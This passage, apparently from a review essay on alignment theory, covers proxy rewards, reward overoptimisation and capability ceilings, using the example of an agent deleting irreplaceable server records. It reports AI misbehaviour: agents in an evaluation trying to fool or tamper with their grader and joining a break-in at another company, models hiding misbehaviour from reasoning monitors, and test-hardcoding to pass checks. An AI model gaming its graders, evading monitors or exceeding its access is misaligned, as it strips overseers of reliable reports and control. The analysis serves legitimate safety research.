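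The proof works by finding the point at which a change in conditions alters the agent's decision. Suppose deletion is completely safe when the backups work, and deletion and compression are equally good when deletion carries a 2/15 risk of losing irreplaceable records. An agent is told the probability that the backups have failed. If it switches from deletion to compression when that probability reaches one third, its choices imply that deletion carries a 40% risk when the backups have failed, because a third of 40% is 2/15.

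Adapting to changes in the world requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals in an unchanged one. Richens and colleagues give the example of two features of the world that change together. An agent can predict both perfectly without knowing which one affects the other, but it needs to know this if someone alters one of them directly.

The proof by Richens and Everitt covers single decisions that don't affect the relevant facts. Deleting one batch qualifies, because the choice doesn't change whether copies exist elsewhere, but a long project that keeps altering the server does not. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result in 2025 to some series of decisions in which the agent's actions change its environment. The 2026 paper considers agents that aren't told which environment they are in, and argues that they must carry the missing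 information in memory.

### The cost of agreeing on objectives

All of these theorems take the agent's goals as given. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, asks how much communication people and AI systems need before they agree about what is good. There are N agents, some of them human, and M objectives, such as privacy or honesty. Each objective gives a score between 0 and 1 to each of D possible states of the world. The agents start with different beliefs and information, then exchange messages and update their beliefs. They reach agreement when, with probability at least 1 − δ, any two agents' expected scores differ by at most ε for every objective.

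For example, suppose an AI expects a plan to score 0.80 on privacy and the user expects 0.75. If their estimates differed by at most 0.1 for every available plan, the AI's choice would be at most 0.2 worse than the best plan by the user's estimates, though both could still be wrong about the facts.

Nayebi gives several lower bounds on the cost of agreement. In the table, ν measures how far apart the agents' initial beliefs are.

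| Agents and method | Cost grows at least in proportion to |
|---|---|
| Unlimited agents, any method | MN² log(1/ε) bits |
| Unlimited agents whose final beliefs stay close enough together | MN²(ν + log(1/ε)) bits |
| Unlimited agents who first establish shared starting beliefs, with each bit changing beliefs only gradually | MN²(Dν + log(1/ε)) bits |
| Limited agents who learn by sampling, in the worst case | Meᴰ samples |

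The first bound applies even to perfectly rational agents with unlimited computing power. Doubling the number of objectives doubles the bound, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it, because every pair has to agree. The number of agents matters less if AI systems only have to agree with people, not with one another. Greater precision raises the bound more slowly, since going from ε = 0.1 to ε = 0.01 only doubles it.

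For a short list of objectives, the first bound is easy to meet. Ignoring a constant factor, two parties who want to agree to within 0.01 on 1,000 objectives need about 27,000 bits, which is a page or two of text. It becomes hard to meet when the number of objectives is extremely large, for example if every possible state of the world needs its own objective. Sixty yes-or-no facts define more than 10¹⁸ possible states.

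Nayebi also shows that agents with unlimited computing power can always reach agreement, after a number of messages at most proportional to MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²). They first exchange messages until their beliefs could have come from a common prior, then continue until their expectations are close. The messages can be as simple as "high", "medium" or "low".

For the guarantee to apply, a limited agent must be able to evaluate an objective in any given state and to sample from any other agent's beliefs, which is a simple way of modelling what others think. The evaluations can be inexact, but they must be feasible. This excludes some of the agents that are hardest to align. A server agent that is told the only copies are gone may be able to score that outcome, but an agent whose objective depends on the result of an impossibly long simulation can't evaluate it, so the theorem doesn't guarantee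 that this agent will ever reach agreement.

Even with both abilities, agents can take an extremely long time to agree. In one of Nayebi's examples, two agents start with the same beliefs and have one objective, with ε and δ both equal to one half. If they must also be hard to distinguish from perfectly rational agents, his estimate of the number of evaluations and samples they need has more than ten trillion digits. This is an upper limit for one method, so a better method might need far fewer.

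### Is reward hacking inevitable?

Nayebi uses the last bound in the table to support his claim that "reward hacking is globally inevitable" in large state spaces. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers did not want. To prove the bound, he constructs two agents whose beliefs differ by a small amount ν and shows that agents that rely on sampling need about 1/ν samples, much as with the rare hazards on the server. In the worst case he considers, ν is about e⁻ᴰ, so with D = 20 states, they need almost 500 million samples.

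The number of states matters only because the construction makes the difference rarer as states are added. Finding a one-in-a-million hazard takes about three million samples, whether there are a thousand states or a billion. Because every score is between 0 and 1, overlooking a state with probability ν changes an expected score by at most ν, so the agents can agree closely on average without finding it. The danger is that an agent may seek out the state for its high score and so make it more likely. The bound shows that undirected sampling is not a reliable way to find every exploitable state with a reasonable number of samples. It applies to a specially constructed case and does not show that an agent will seek out such a state, so "inevitable" is too strong.

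Nayebi recommends concentrating tests on the situations where mistakes would do the most harm, and agreeing on a small set of objectives instead of trying to specify all human values. His corrigible agent, with its five objectives, is one attempt to do this.

One objection is that training already supplies a huge amount of information. A language model may learn from 30 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, which is roughly 10¹⁵ bits and more than the model can store. Human values might be very complicated but still possible to deduce from that text. Developers would then only have to give the model a short pointer to the right part of what it had learned. Nayebi has answered that a pointer is an index to a large set of possibilities, which the model must have learned to distinguish during training. In his view, the bound applies wherever the bits come from. One reply is that some bits are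 much easier to obtain than others.

Both sides have a point, because the seriousness of the first bound depends on the number of objectives. For two parties and a precision of 0.01, a billion objectives would require about 27 billion bits, tens of thousands of times less than the training data contains. An objective for every combination of 60 yes-or-no facts would require about 30,000 times more than the training data contains. The bound is therefore a serious obstacle only if human values are close to this second case, with so little structure that a model could rarely infer one judgement from another. Human values are probably much more regular than that, since people teach them to children with far fewer examples.

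A large amount of text may also lack the information an agent needs. An agent can learn from books and articles about auditing that companies must keep certain records, even if it has never experienced a ruined audit, but it can't learn from them which batch on this server contains the only copies.

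## Can greater competence break a guarantee that held before?

An agent that does not know which files matter may still be harmless if it is too weak to delete them. If its designers make it better at finding and carrying out plans without changing its objective, it may start to find harmful plans too. The capability ceiling is the level of ability above which an agent with a flawed objective stops being safe.

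### Attributes the agent ignores

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world as a list of attributes that a person cares about. Her utility rises with each attribute, but resources are limited, so beyond some point one attribute can rise only if another falls. She gives an agent a proxy reward that depends on only some of the attributes. The agent then gradually changes the world until it has maximized the proxy reward.

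Their example is a content recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four. Their squares can add up to at most 100, so utility is highest, at 20, when each is 5. Suppose the four start at 1, 3, 6 and 6, and none can fall below zero. Well-being is hard to measure, so the proxy reward counts only revenue and engagement.

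| Stage | Revenue and engagement (proxy) | Diversity and well-being | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| Spare resources used up | 7.5 | 12 | 19.5 |
| Halfway | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 12.8 | 6 | 18.8 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 14.1 | 0 | 14.1 |

The system is useful at first because it uses spare resources. It reaches the best possible state by accident, then continues past it because the proxy can still rise, and leaves its designers worse off than when it started. A weaker system that could get no further than the best state would have left them there.

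The loss in this example has a limit because diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the loss can be unlimited if, for every level of utility, the possible states with at least that utility form a compact set. Roughly, this means that no attribute can change by an unlimited amount while the person stays at least that well off. Under this condition, an agent that fully optimises any incomplete proxy will bring utility down to or below any given level, however low, if an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

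The proof starts from the state with the highest proxy reward among those at or above the chosen level of utility. The agent can raise the proxy reward further by giving up a little more of the omitted attribute, but any state it prefers to this one must lie below the chosen level.

The condition does not always hold. Suppose two attributes can total at most 10 and a person values only their sum. An agent that cares about just the first can move from 5 and 5 to 1,000 and −990, which leaves her exactly as well off. Losses grow without limit when further gains in one attribute become worth less and less compared with what they take from the others. The omitted attribute must also be able to fall very low. The company on the server can lose at most 30 from losing its records, so the agent there can do serious but not unlimited harm.

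One remedy is to make the agent hold the omitted attributes fixed. The recommender would then stop at a utility of 19.5, but it would have to protect attributes that nobody had told it about. Another remedy is for the person to keep changing the proxy so that it rewards whichever attributes currently bring her the most utility for the resources they use. In this example, those are the attributes with the lowest values. She rewards revenue and engagement until all four attributes reach 5, and then stops the system.

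This second remedy also has a capability ceiling. It works only if the agent changes the world slowly compared with how quickly people react, does not prevent them from changing its reward, and does not waste resources. If the agent might destroy a great deal of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, the best worst-case policy is to switch it off at once.

### How much a proxy has to convey

The three-state example in Marklund and colleagues (2025) depends on one particular mistake in the reward. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that for a sufficiently capable agent, almost any fixed reward for outcomes will lead to disaster unless its designers supply an enormous amount of information.

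Outcome rewards depend only on what the agent achieves, not on how it does so. A designer can reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it, whereas a reward for imitating researchers would limit the agent to methods they already use. Outcome rewards are valuable because they let the agent find new methods, but the agent can also find methods that no one would approve of.

The designer sends the agent a message about the true reward, such as a set of choices between pairs of outcomes, and the agent builds a proxy reward from it. The mutual information between the true reward and the proxy measures, in bits, how much the proxy reveals about what the designer wants. This quantity cannot exceed the length of the message.

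Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic if its average true reward is below a chosen threshold between two baselines. The first is the highest average true reward of any policy chosen without knowledge of the environment or the reward. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network would fall over, which is useless but harmless. The second is the highest average true reward that results when an agent that knows its environment perfectly maximises a reward function containing no information about what people want. A superintelligent robot with an arbitrary reward might rearrange the world so that it contains nothing people value.

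The main theorem gives a lower bound on the information that the proxy must contain to keep the average at or above the threshold:

bits needed ≥ D(T, B) / p.

T is the threshold. B is the average true reward under the uninformed reward function plus half its standard deviation. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different two probabilities are, so it grows as B approaches zero. p is the attainability of the most attainable outcome. An outcome's attainability is the highest probability with which an agent that knows its environment could bring it about, averaged over the environments that might be the real one.

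In the simplest version, every outcome is either safe or unsafe. If one in 1,000 is safe and the designer wants a safe result at least half the time, D is about 4 bits. If every outcome were attainable, the designer could name a safe one. But if each outcome has only a one-in-a-billion chance of being attainable, the designer needs a long list of alternatives in case the first choices are impossible. The bound then rises to about 4 billion bits, or 500 megabytes.

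That is a lot to write by hand but very little compared with the roughly 10¹⁵ bits of text that may go into training a language model. Attainability would have to be below one in 250 trillion to exceed 10¹⁵ bits in this example. Marklund and colleagues expect real cases to be much worse. They describe an agent that maintains software for a company, where an outcome is the entire stream of future requests, data and logs. Specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and the designer might need to specify millions or billions of outcomes. However, it takes terabytes only to describe an outcome completely. Finding some safe outcome takes about 10 bits if one in 1,000 is safe, although safe streams of data may be far rarer.

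The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent. Under this assumption, an agent that learns that losing the March records would be a disaster learns nothing about losing the April records. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version in which outcomes fall into groups. The agent generalises perfectly within a group and not at all between groups, and p becomes the attainability of a whole group. They argue that this may hardly change the bound, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together.

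This argument is unconvincing for large groups of outcomes. Any exact log of the server's next year is extremely unlikely, but a capable agent can almost always bring about some outcome in which the records survive. If all those outcomes form one group, p is close to 1 and the bound falls to a few bits. A bound that low gives no reason to expect a catastrophe, though it does not show that a simple proxy is safe. As in the dispute over how hard it is to agree on objectives, much depends on how regular human values are.

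### Perfect knowledge and limited pressure

The agent in the catastrophe theorem knows its environment exactly and chooses a policy that exactly maximises its proxy reward. No program can do this for every environment that AIXI considers, and even with a known model, the planning may be intractable. The theorem therefore describes a limiting case, and it does not establish how close to that case an agent must come before it is dangerous.

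Planning errors do not reliably make the agent safer. A server agent that sees only rewards of 10, 6 and 5 will delete the files if its planning error is below 4. With a larger error, it might compress them or still delete them.

Marklund and colleagues prove a result about weaker agents, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Their limited agent starts by choosing at random among the best uninformed policies, then shifts towards those with a higher proxy reward according to the quantal-response formula, exp(λW). Here W is a policy's expected proxy reward and λ is the optimisation pressure. If some of the starting policies are better than others, for any amount of information above zero there is a proxy and a value of λ that give a better average result than the harmless baseline.

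The same formula shows how a little pressure can help but more can hurt. Suppose the server agent sees only the visible reward and chooses among a million scripts. Half compress the files, one deletes them, and the rest do nothing.

| λ | Chance of deletion | Average visible reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 0.01% | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 0.6% | 6.0 | 5.8 |
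| 3 | 25% | 7.0 | −0.4 |
| 4 | 95% | 9.8 | −18.6 |

At λ = 1, the agent has learned to compress files instead of doing nothing, and the harmful script is too rare to matter. By λ = 4, the agent nearly always finds that script.

Goldilocks' Law proves only that a useful combination of proxy and pressure exists. The improvement might be tiny, and the theorem gives no method for finding the right λ. The limited agent also knows its environment perfectly, because W is the true expected proxy reward of each policy. The result is therefore about how strongly an agent selects for high scores. An agent that selects strongly but has a poor model of the world could behave quite differently.

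### Tests that a dangerous agent can pass

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* considers an agent that must pass a test of similarity to human values before researchers deploy it, and uses a number k to measure the agent's optimising power. At k = 0 the agent leaves the probabilities of states of the world unchanged. As k rises, the average value of the world by the agent's own standards never falls, and in the limit the agent almost always reaches states it considers close to the best. The exponential rule in the script example is one such optimiser, with λ as k.

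An agent's values are catastrophic if, in the limit, they reduce human value to its lowest possible level for every starting distribution and every kind of optimiser. In a weaker version of the definition, human value need only fall to some chosen level η or below.

The three frameworks use different tests. In the first, the world has finitely many states, and an agent passes if it disagrees with people about at most a fraction β of them. If people consider no state perfect, some catastrophic agent passes whenever β allows even one disagreement. For example, two trains approach a junction whose two switches give four possible states. People value three of them at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, a crash, at 0. An agent that agrees about the first three but values the crash at 1 is wrong about only a quarter of the states, and with enough power it will cause the crash. With 30 switches, an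 agent with a single disagreement would be wrong about less than one in a billion states.

The second framework has a continuous range of states. The agent passes if it rarely disagrees with people by more than a set tolerance. Some catastrophic agent can pass however strict the test is, because a random sample will hardly ever include a narrow spike in the agent's values at the worst state.

The third framework responds to Neth's 2026 criticism of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, which is that a simplified proxy need not leave out any attribute. In this framework, the agent cares about every attribute that people care about, but it may trade them off differently. A possible state is on the frontier if no attribute can improve without another getting worse. Some agent of this kind will bring human value down to η or below if and only if people value some state on the frontier at η or less.

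In the recommender example, the worst states on the frontier have one attribute at 10 and the rest at zero, for a utility of 10, so no agent of this kind can push utility below 10 in the limit. But including every attribute in the proxy does not guarantee improvement. A proxy that counts all four attributes but gives revenue ten times the weight of the others leads to a utility of about 12.8, compared with 14.1 for the proxy that ignored diversity and well-being.

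These results differ from the other two papers in how common they show bad proxies to be:

| Work | Which proxies fail under full optimisation |
|---|---|
| Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell | every proxy that omits an attribute, under the stated conditions |
| Marklund and colleagues | those with too little information, on average |
| *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* | at least one that passes the test |

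*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* acknowledges that the spike in its proof is unnatural and that its results do not show how likely training is to produce such values. It recommends designs that limit optimisation pressure, such as quantilizers, which choose at random among the better actions.

The first two tests limit how often the agent's values are wrong, but not the size of the errors. The 2e bound requires a limit on the error in every state, and would then hold however powerful the agent became. A low error rate is not enough, because a powerful agent seeks out the states it overrates.

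### Evidence from trained systems

Experiments have shown the same rise and fall since at least 2022, when Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt trained agents on flawed rewards in four simulated environments. They varied the size of the agents' networks, the length of training and other aspects of ability. More capable agents often got a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward, and in some cases the true reward dropped suddenly at a certain level of ability.

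Also in 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect in language models. A reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human judgement, and they trained proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters to imitate it. When a system generated several responses and kept the one with the highest proxy score, the change in the true score closely followed

d(a − bd),

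where d measures how far the selection had moved the system from its original behaviour, and a and b depend on the proxy. The true score peaks at d = a/2b, and by twice that distance the whole gain has disappeared. Larger proxies allowed more improvement before the decline. But larger language models did not exploit the proxy more than smaller ones. In this experiment, the danger came from more optimisation and not from a bigger model.

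Researchers have since found the same problem in more capable systems. In the mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the solver's accuracy peaked and then fell while its reward kept rising, and it learned to exploit an even weaker judge sooner. So the ceiling on accuracy depended on the judge as well as the solver, and the developers could raise it by improving the judge.

More capable agents can also attack the evaluation. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes an evaluation at OpenAI in 2026 in which roughly 1,200 agents spent much of their effort trying to understand, fool or tamper with the system that graded them. About 700 of them took part in a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face. The paper also cites a 2025 experiment in which developers penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour visible in their reasoning. Under strong optimisation,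 the models learned to hide the misbehaviour instead of stopping it.

A weak agent could not have broken into another company, so the OpenAI case shows that greater competence can create new ways for a flawed objective to cause harm. But it was one incident and didn't compare agents of different ability. The controlled experiments are better evidence of a ceiling, though mostly of one on the amount of training or selection against a fixed proxy.

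### When AI systems no longer need people

Two recent models cover another way competence could end an arrangement that used to work. People and AI systems may cooperate because each needs the other, but a sufficiently capable AI might stop needing people.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models this as bargaining over a fixed supply of resources. Suppose people need a fifth of the resources to be as well off as they were before AI. An AI that doesn't care about them will agree to give them that share only if its output would fall by more than a fifth without their help, or if they could do it enough harm by refusing to cooperate. Capability affects the AI's decision only because Mohseni assumes that more capable AI systems will depend less on people.

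Once an AI is fully independent, people are better off than before only if it cares about them. Let α be the weight the AI gives to people's welfare and 1 − α the weight it gives to its own goal. If κ is the AI's capability, x the share people need and b their welfare before AI, then α must exceed at least

κx / (κx + b).

In the model, b is about 0.63. With x = 0.2, the required weight α is at least 0.24 at a capability of 1, 0.76 at 10 and 0.97 at 100. An AI that cares about people only through a proxy does worse. If its α is 0.9 but the proxy responds only half as strongly to changes in human welfare, the AI behaves as if α were about 0.82. At a capability of 20, the required weight is at least 0.86, so this AI fails, but an AI with the same α that cared about welfare directly could still pass. The required weight approaches 1 only if the AI can always use more resources to further its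 goal. It stays lower if people's ability to benefit from resources grows as fast as the AI's.

Lo and Zhao use an evolutionary model instead. Families of AI systems share software and hardware, so they sometimes fail together. People can choose to restore the systems that have helped them, which makes helping people a kind of insurance. Suppose these failures occur in 2% of AI generations and helping uses 10% of a system's resources. Even if people always identify the helpful systems correctly, natural selection favours helpful behaviour at most 20% of the time. If AI systems can restore themselves with more than about 20% of people's capacity to do so, selection favours not helping.

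The human population may need more than a little help to survive. If it needs AI systems to be helpful at least 10% of the time, the limit on self-restoration falls to about 10% of human capacity. Even if AI systems can't restore themselves at all, people have to direct their support correctly about 92% of the time. The model therefore requires a minimum level of human competence as well as a limit on AI competence.

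Both models greatly simplify large populations, and their numbers are only illustrative. The models are more useful for identifying what to monitor, such as how much AI systems still depend on people, than for predicting when cooperation might fail.

### When a safe range exists

A flawed objective is usable only if the competence threshold is below the capability ceiling, so that an agent with ability between the two is both useful and safe. For the careless progress reward, this range included only agents that looked one or two steps ahead.

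In the script example, the range depends on how common the harmful scripts are. Suppose the company will use the agent only if its average true reward is at least 5, the reward for asking the administrator. As before, half the scripts compress the files, and the rest either delete them or do nothing.

| Scripts that delete the files | Values of λ that give at least 5 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.27 to 2.48 |
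| 1 in 1,000 | 0.30 to 0.73 |
| 1 in 100 | none |

The lower limit hardly moves because it depends on how strongly the agent must select before it prefers compression to doing nothing. The upper limit falls quickly as harmful scripts become easier to find. When one script in 100 is harmful, the best possible average is about 3.9, so no amount of pressure makes the agent worth using.

The threshold and the ceiling may also concern different abilities. In this example both apply to selection pressure, but an agent can learn more about what people want without getting better at search. Better knowledge raises the ceiling: if the agent learned the full penalty for deletion, it would avoid the harmful script at any λ, and more pressure would only help. If only its search improves, an agent with a flawed objective moves towards the ceiling. Both probably improve together in most AI development,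 and safety then depends on whether the agent corrects its worst mistakes about value before it becomes able to exploit them.

There is no ceiling on competence if the agent's evaluation error stays below half the margin for every option, including those that its new abilities open up. An agent that gains access to the backup system can do things its designers never tested, and its estimates for those actions may be much less accurate than for the old ones.

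Developers who approach the ceiling from below can also miss it. If one script in a million were harmful, testers who ran the agent 100 times at λ = 2 would have a 55% chance of seeing no deletion. But at λ = 3, the agent would delete the files in about one run in four.

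## How far are present-day AI systems from the agents in the theorems?

The agent that chose among a million scripts had an expected reward for each one and favoured the scripts with higher expected rewards. A language model, the kind of system behind most present-day AI assistants, may not contain any expected rewards. It turns text into probabilities for the next piece of text, and it can become very good at a task without calculating the expected reward of each possible response.

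### What reward does in training

Developers first train a language model to predict a large body of text. Most then use reinforcement learning. The model produces responses, a scoring program gives each one a number, and the training algorithm makes responses with above-average scores more likely. In the simplest version, a policy-gradient method, each parameter θ of the network changes by

η · (r − b) · ∂ log π(a)/∂θ,

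where π(a) is the probability the model gave to response a, r is the reward, b is the average reward, and η sets the size of the step.

Suppose a tiny model for the company's server has one parameter, z, and can only delete or compress. It deletes with probability 1/(1 + exp(−z)), which is one half at z = 0. The scoring program counts only the visible rewards, 10 for deleting and 6 for compressing, so the average reward is 8. If the model deletes, its reward is 2 above average. With η = 0.1, z rises to 0.1 and the probability of deletion rises to 52.5%. If the model compresses, its reward is 2 below average, and z rises by the same amount.

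After enough steps, the model deletes almost every time, but the only lasting effect of training is a large value of z. The numbers 10 and 6 appear nowhere in the model. If the company later corrected the scoring program to give −20 for deletion, the model would keep deleting until someone trained it again.

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay from 2022, Alex Turner argues that this kind of training shapes how a network computes without making reward its goal. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. In his example, such an agent would rather receive the reward for eating pizza than eat the pizza. The definition depends only on the agent's choices, so an agent could meet it without representing reward internally. In a note added in 2023, Turner limits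 the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods.

Critics think even this is too broad, because policy-gradient training doesn't restrict what the network computes. It could therefore produce a network that predicts the consequences of its actions and picks those with the highest expected reward. Other critics point out that language models often get high scores by cheating. Turner replies that when a model passes a program's tests by writing the expected answers into the program, it has found an unintended solution, which is different from pursuing the score for its own sake.

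Even if the critics are right about some models, the training method does not ensure that a model estimates its reward. Without such estimates, the 2e bound does not apply, and an observer can measure only the model's regret.

### Which reward function?

To measure regret, the observer has to decide what the model's full reward function is. It could be the score used in training, the developer's written rules for the model, or the preferences that best explain the model's choices. For example, the model might delete a batch that contains irreplaceable records when the written rules require it to protect the company's data.

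| Candidate | Best option | Regret from deleting |
|---|---|---|
| Training score | delete | 0 |
| Written rules, valued as the company would | compress | 26 |
| Preferences inferred by assuming the model picks its favourite | delete | 0 |

The training score is a number, but the model usually cannot run the scoring program when it acts, and the score is only a proxy for what the developer wants. Written rules are closer to the developer's intentions, but they don't come with numbers and they leave many conflicts to judgement, so the 26 in the table depends on how the company itself values its records. The model looks perfect here under inferred preferences only because the observer assumed that it chooses perfectly. The written rules are probably the best of the three, despite being the hardest to compute, because an alignment guarantee concerns the principal's standards.

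Qian, Storkey and He (2026), in *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, assume that a true value function exists but is hidden. They add up an agent's regret at each step of a task and bound the difference between the totals in training and in use. One part of the bound covers changes in the environment, and another covers the limits of what the agent could learn from training.

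Both parts can grow with the square of the number of steps. One term in the learning part is 3H²√(ln(4H/δ)/2T), where H is the number of steps, T is the number of training episodes and δ is the permitted probability that the bound fails. If each step is worth at most 1, a 100-step task needs about four billion episodes to bring this term below 1 with 95% confidence. Qian and colleagues tested their predictions on two small simulated tasks, driving a taxi around a grid and walking beside a cliff. Changing the environment increased the regret, as they expected, and training under varied conditions reduced it. But nobody has a table of true values for the tasks people give to language models.

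### Estimating what a game is worth

The rules of a simple board game determine the value of every position. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which language models and people judged games before playing them. The study used 121 two-player games on a grid, most of them new variants of tic-tac-toe that the models were unlikely to have seen in training. Models and people estimated each game's expected payoff and how much fun it would be. About 20 people judged each game on each question, and each model answered 20 times.

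For 78 of the games, the researchers could estimate the payoff under the best possible play, which was always −1, 0 or 1.

| Source of the estimate | Within 0.5 of the best-play payoff | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated random play | 57% | 0.43 |
| GPT-4, with written reasoning | 59% | 0.42 |
| People | 69% | 0.32 |
| o1 | 72% | 0.35 |
| o3 | 83% | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 | 88% | 0.15 |
| Program that searches through possible moves | 91% | 0.06 |

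These models date from 2023 to 2025, and newer ones may do better. The column for estimates within 0.5 matters because two games with different payoffs differ by at least 1, so half the margin is at least 0.5. GPT-5's estimates fell outside this range on 12% of games. If its misses were independent, both estimates would be within 0.5 in only about 77% of choices between two games. GPT-5 might still choose correctly in many of the other cases, but the half-margin rule would not guarantee it.

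GPT-5's estimates were closer to perfect play than o3's but further from people's judgements. This could be a disadvantage for an assistant that recommends games to beginners, because their expected payoff depends on how beginners play. Collins and colleagues also found it harder to get GPT-5 to imitate a novice than o3 to imitate an expert.

Estimating a payoff mostly tests prediction and search, since the rules set what a win is worth. Judging how much fun a game would be is closer to scoring. Models that reasoned before answering generally matched people's ratings better than those that didn't, but among the reasoning models, the more advanced ones were not consistently better. Working out how much a company would mind losing its records is more like judging fun than estimating a payoff.

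### Predicting people and choosing moves

An agent that learns people's preferences from their behaviour also needs to predict that behaviour. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of models. Each pair consisted of a model trained only to predict text and a version trained further, typically to give responses that people approve of. Both had to predict 10,050 decisions that people had made in multi-round games, such as bargaining over money or deciding whether to trust a seller.

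The text-only model's predictions correlated better with people's decisions than the further-trained model's in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. The results reversed in one-round games, where the further-trained models won about four times as often as they lost, and in choices between lotteries, where they won about twice as often. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the additional training shifts a model's predictions towards how people ought to behave. This shift helps the model predict people's decisions until the players have a history and start to retaliate and return favours. The counts don't measure the size of the differences, and the experiment didn't test the models' own choices.

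The result still matters for agents that are supposed to learn from human correction. An agent that overestimates how reasonable people are will treat a careless approval as strong evidence that the action was good.

In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) tested the choices of six models in a version of rock-paper-scissors. A win with rock scores 4 to 0, any other win scores 3 to 1, and a draw gives each player 2. In equilibrium, a player chooses paper half the time and each of the other moves a quarter of the time. The models also played against two simple programs. The "win-stay" program repeats its move after a win and copies its opponent's last move after a loss. The "lose-stay" program repeats its move after a loss and copies its opponent's last move after a win.

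| Player | Average lead over "win-stay" | Average lead over "lose-stay" |
|---|---|---|
| People | 6.3 points | 24.7 points |
| Six models | 14.6 points | −15.6 points |

If the lose-stay program always follows its rule, anyone who beats it once can win every later round by repeating that move. People took some advantage of this, but the models lost on average. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, lost by 53 points, while Claude 3.7 won by 13. All the models had the full table of payoffs, so they failed at predicting their opponent's next move or acting on that prediction, not at scoring.

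The models behaved more like people in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. People cooperated 9% of the time when the game lasted only one round, and 38% when it had a 75% chance of continuing after each round. The models also cooperated more when the game might continue, though Zheng and colleagues found that they applied such rules more rigidly than people did. All six models are now old, and their scores are weak evidence of how well current ones would play.

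### Systematic and erratic errors

Two models can be equally inaccurate in very different ways. Suppose compression is worth 6. One model always estimates 10, while another estimates 2 half the time and 10 half the time. Both have an average squared error of 16. The first model's error is entirely systematic, because every attempt goes wrong in the same way. The second model's estimates average exactly 6, so its error is entirely erratic. In general,

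error = bias² + variance,

where bias is the distance between the average estimate and the truth, and variance measures how much the estimates differ from one another.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) measured what share of error comes from variance for Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about AI safety. The models usually attempted each task at least 30 times.

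The erratic share rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take more reasoning, which might explain the result, so the researchers also compared different attempts at the same question. Attempts longer than the median were more erratic than shorter ones, although their average accuracy was similar.

The effect of model size depended on the task. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall, but their remaining errors were more systematic on easy questions. On the hardest questions, the remaining errors tended to become more erratic with size, although that trend was noisy. In an artificial task, the researchers trained networks of different sizes to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. Bias fell faster than variance as size increased, which suggests that the networks learned the correct target sooner than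 they learned to reach it reliably.

The erratic share of a model's error can rise even as its behaviour becomes less erratic in absolute terms. If bias² falls from 12 to 1 and variance falls from 4 to 3, the erratic share rises from 25% to 75%, although both kinds of error have fallen.

Averaging several attempts reduces erratic error. When the researchers combined answers from o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts, while bias stayed the same. At that rate, averaging 32 attempts makes the typical erratic error almost six times smaller. An agent that can estimate an option's value many times before acting could therefore remove much of its erratic error, but not its systematic error. Averaging cannot correct an action the agent has already taken, such as deleting the records.

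Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced AI on complex tasks to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But their main tests had clear right answers, and they believe the objectives behind those tasks were not seriously misspecified. They warn that if developers train a model on the wrong objective, systematic error could come to dominate as the model becomes more capable. The server agent that never sees the −30 is in this position and would delete the files on every attempt.

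### Succeeding half the time

The best-known measure of what AI systems can do is the 50% time horizon used by METR, an organisation that tests them. A model's horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. On the task set that METR (2026) introduced in January, this horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, compared with 165 days on the old set. The change of tasks also raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and lowered that for one version of GPT-4 by 57%, so estimates for individual models are quite uncertain.

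Requiring a higher success rate shortens the horizon. For GPT-4, it falls from about four minutes at 50% success to 37 seconds at 80%. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, it falls from more than ten hours to about one hour.

Most guarantees require a success rate far above even 80%. If the chance of success follows a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length, the two figures for Opus 4.6 imply a 99% horizon of roughly ten seconds and a 99.9% horizon of a fraction of a second. Both are unrealistic as estimates because they extend the curve far beyond the range where the tests provide good evidence. We can learn little about one-in-a-thousand failures from tests of success at 50% or 80%.

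Time horizons also don't distinguish harmless failures from harmful ones. An agent that gives up and an agent that destroys the company's records have both failed the task. An agent could even pass the test by destroying the records to free the required amount of space. So an 80% success rate is compatible with almost any rate of disasters.

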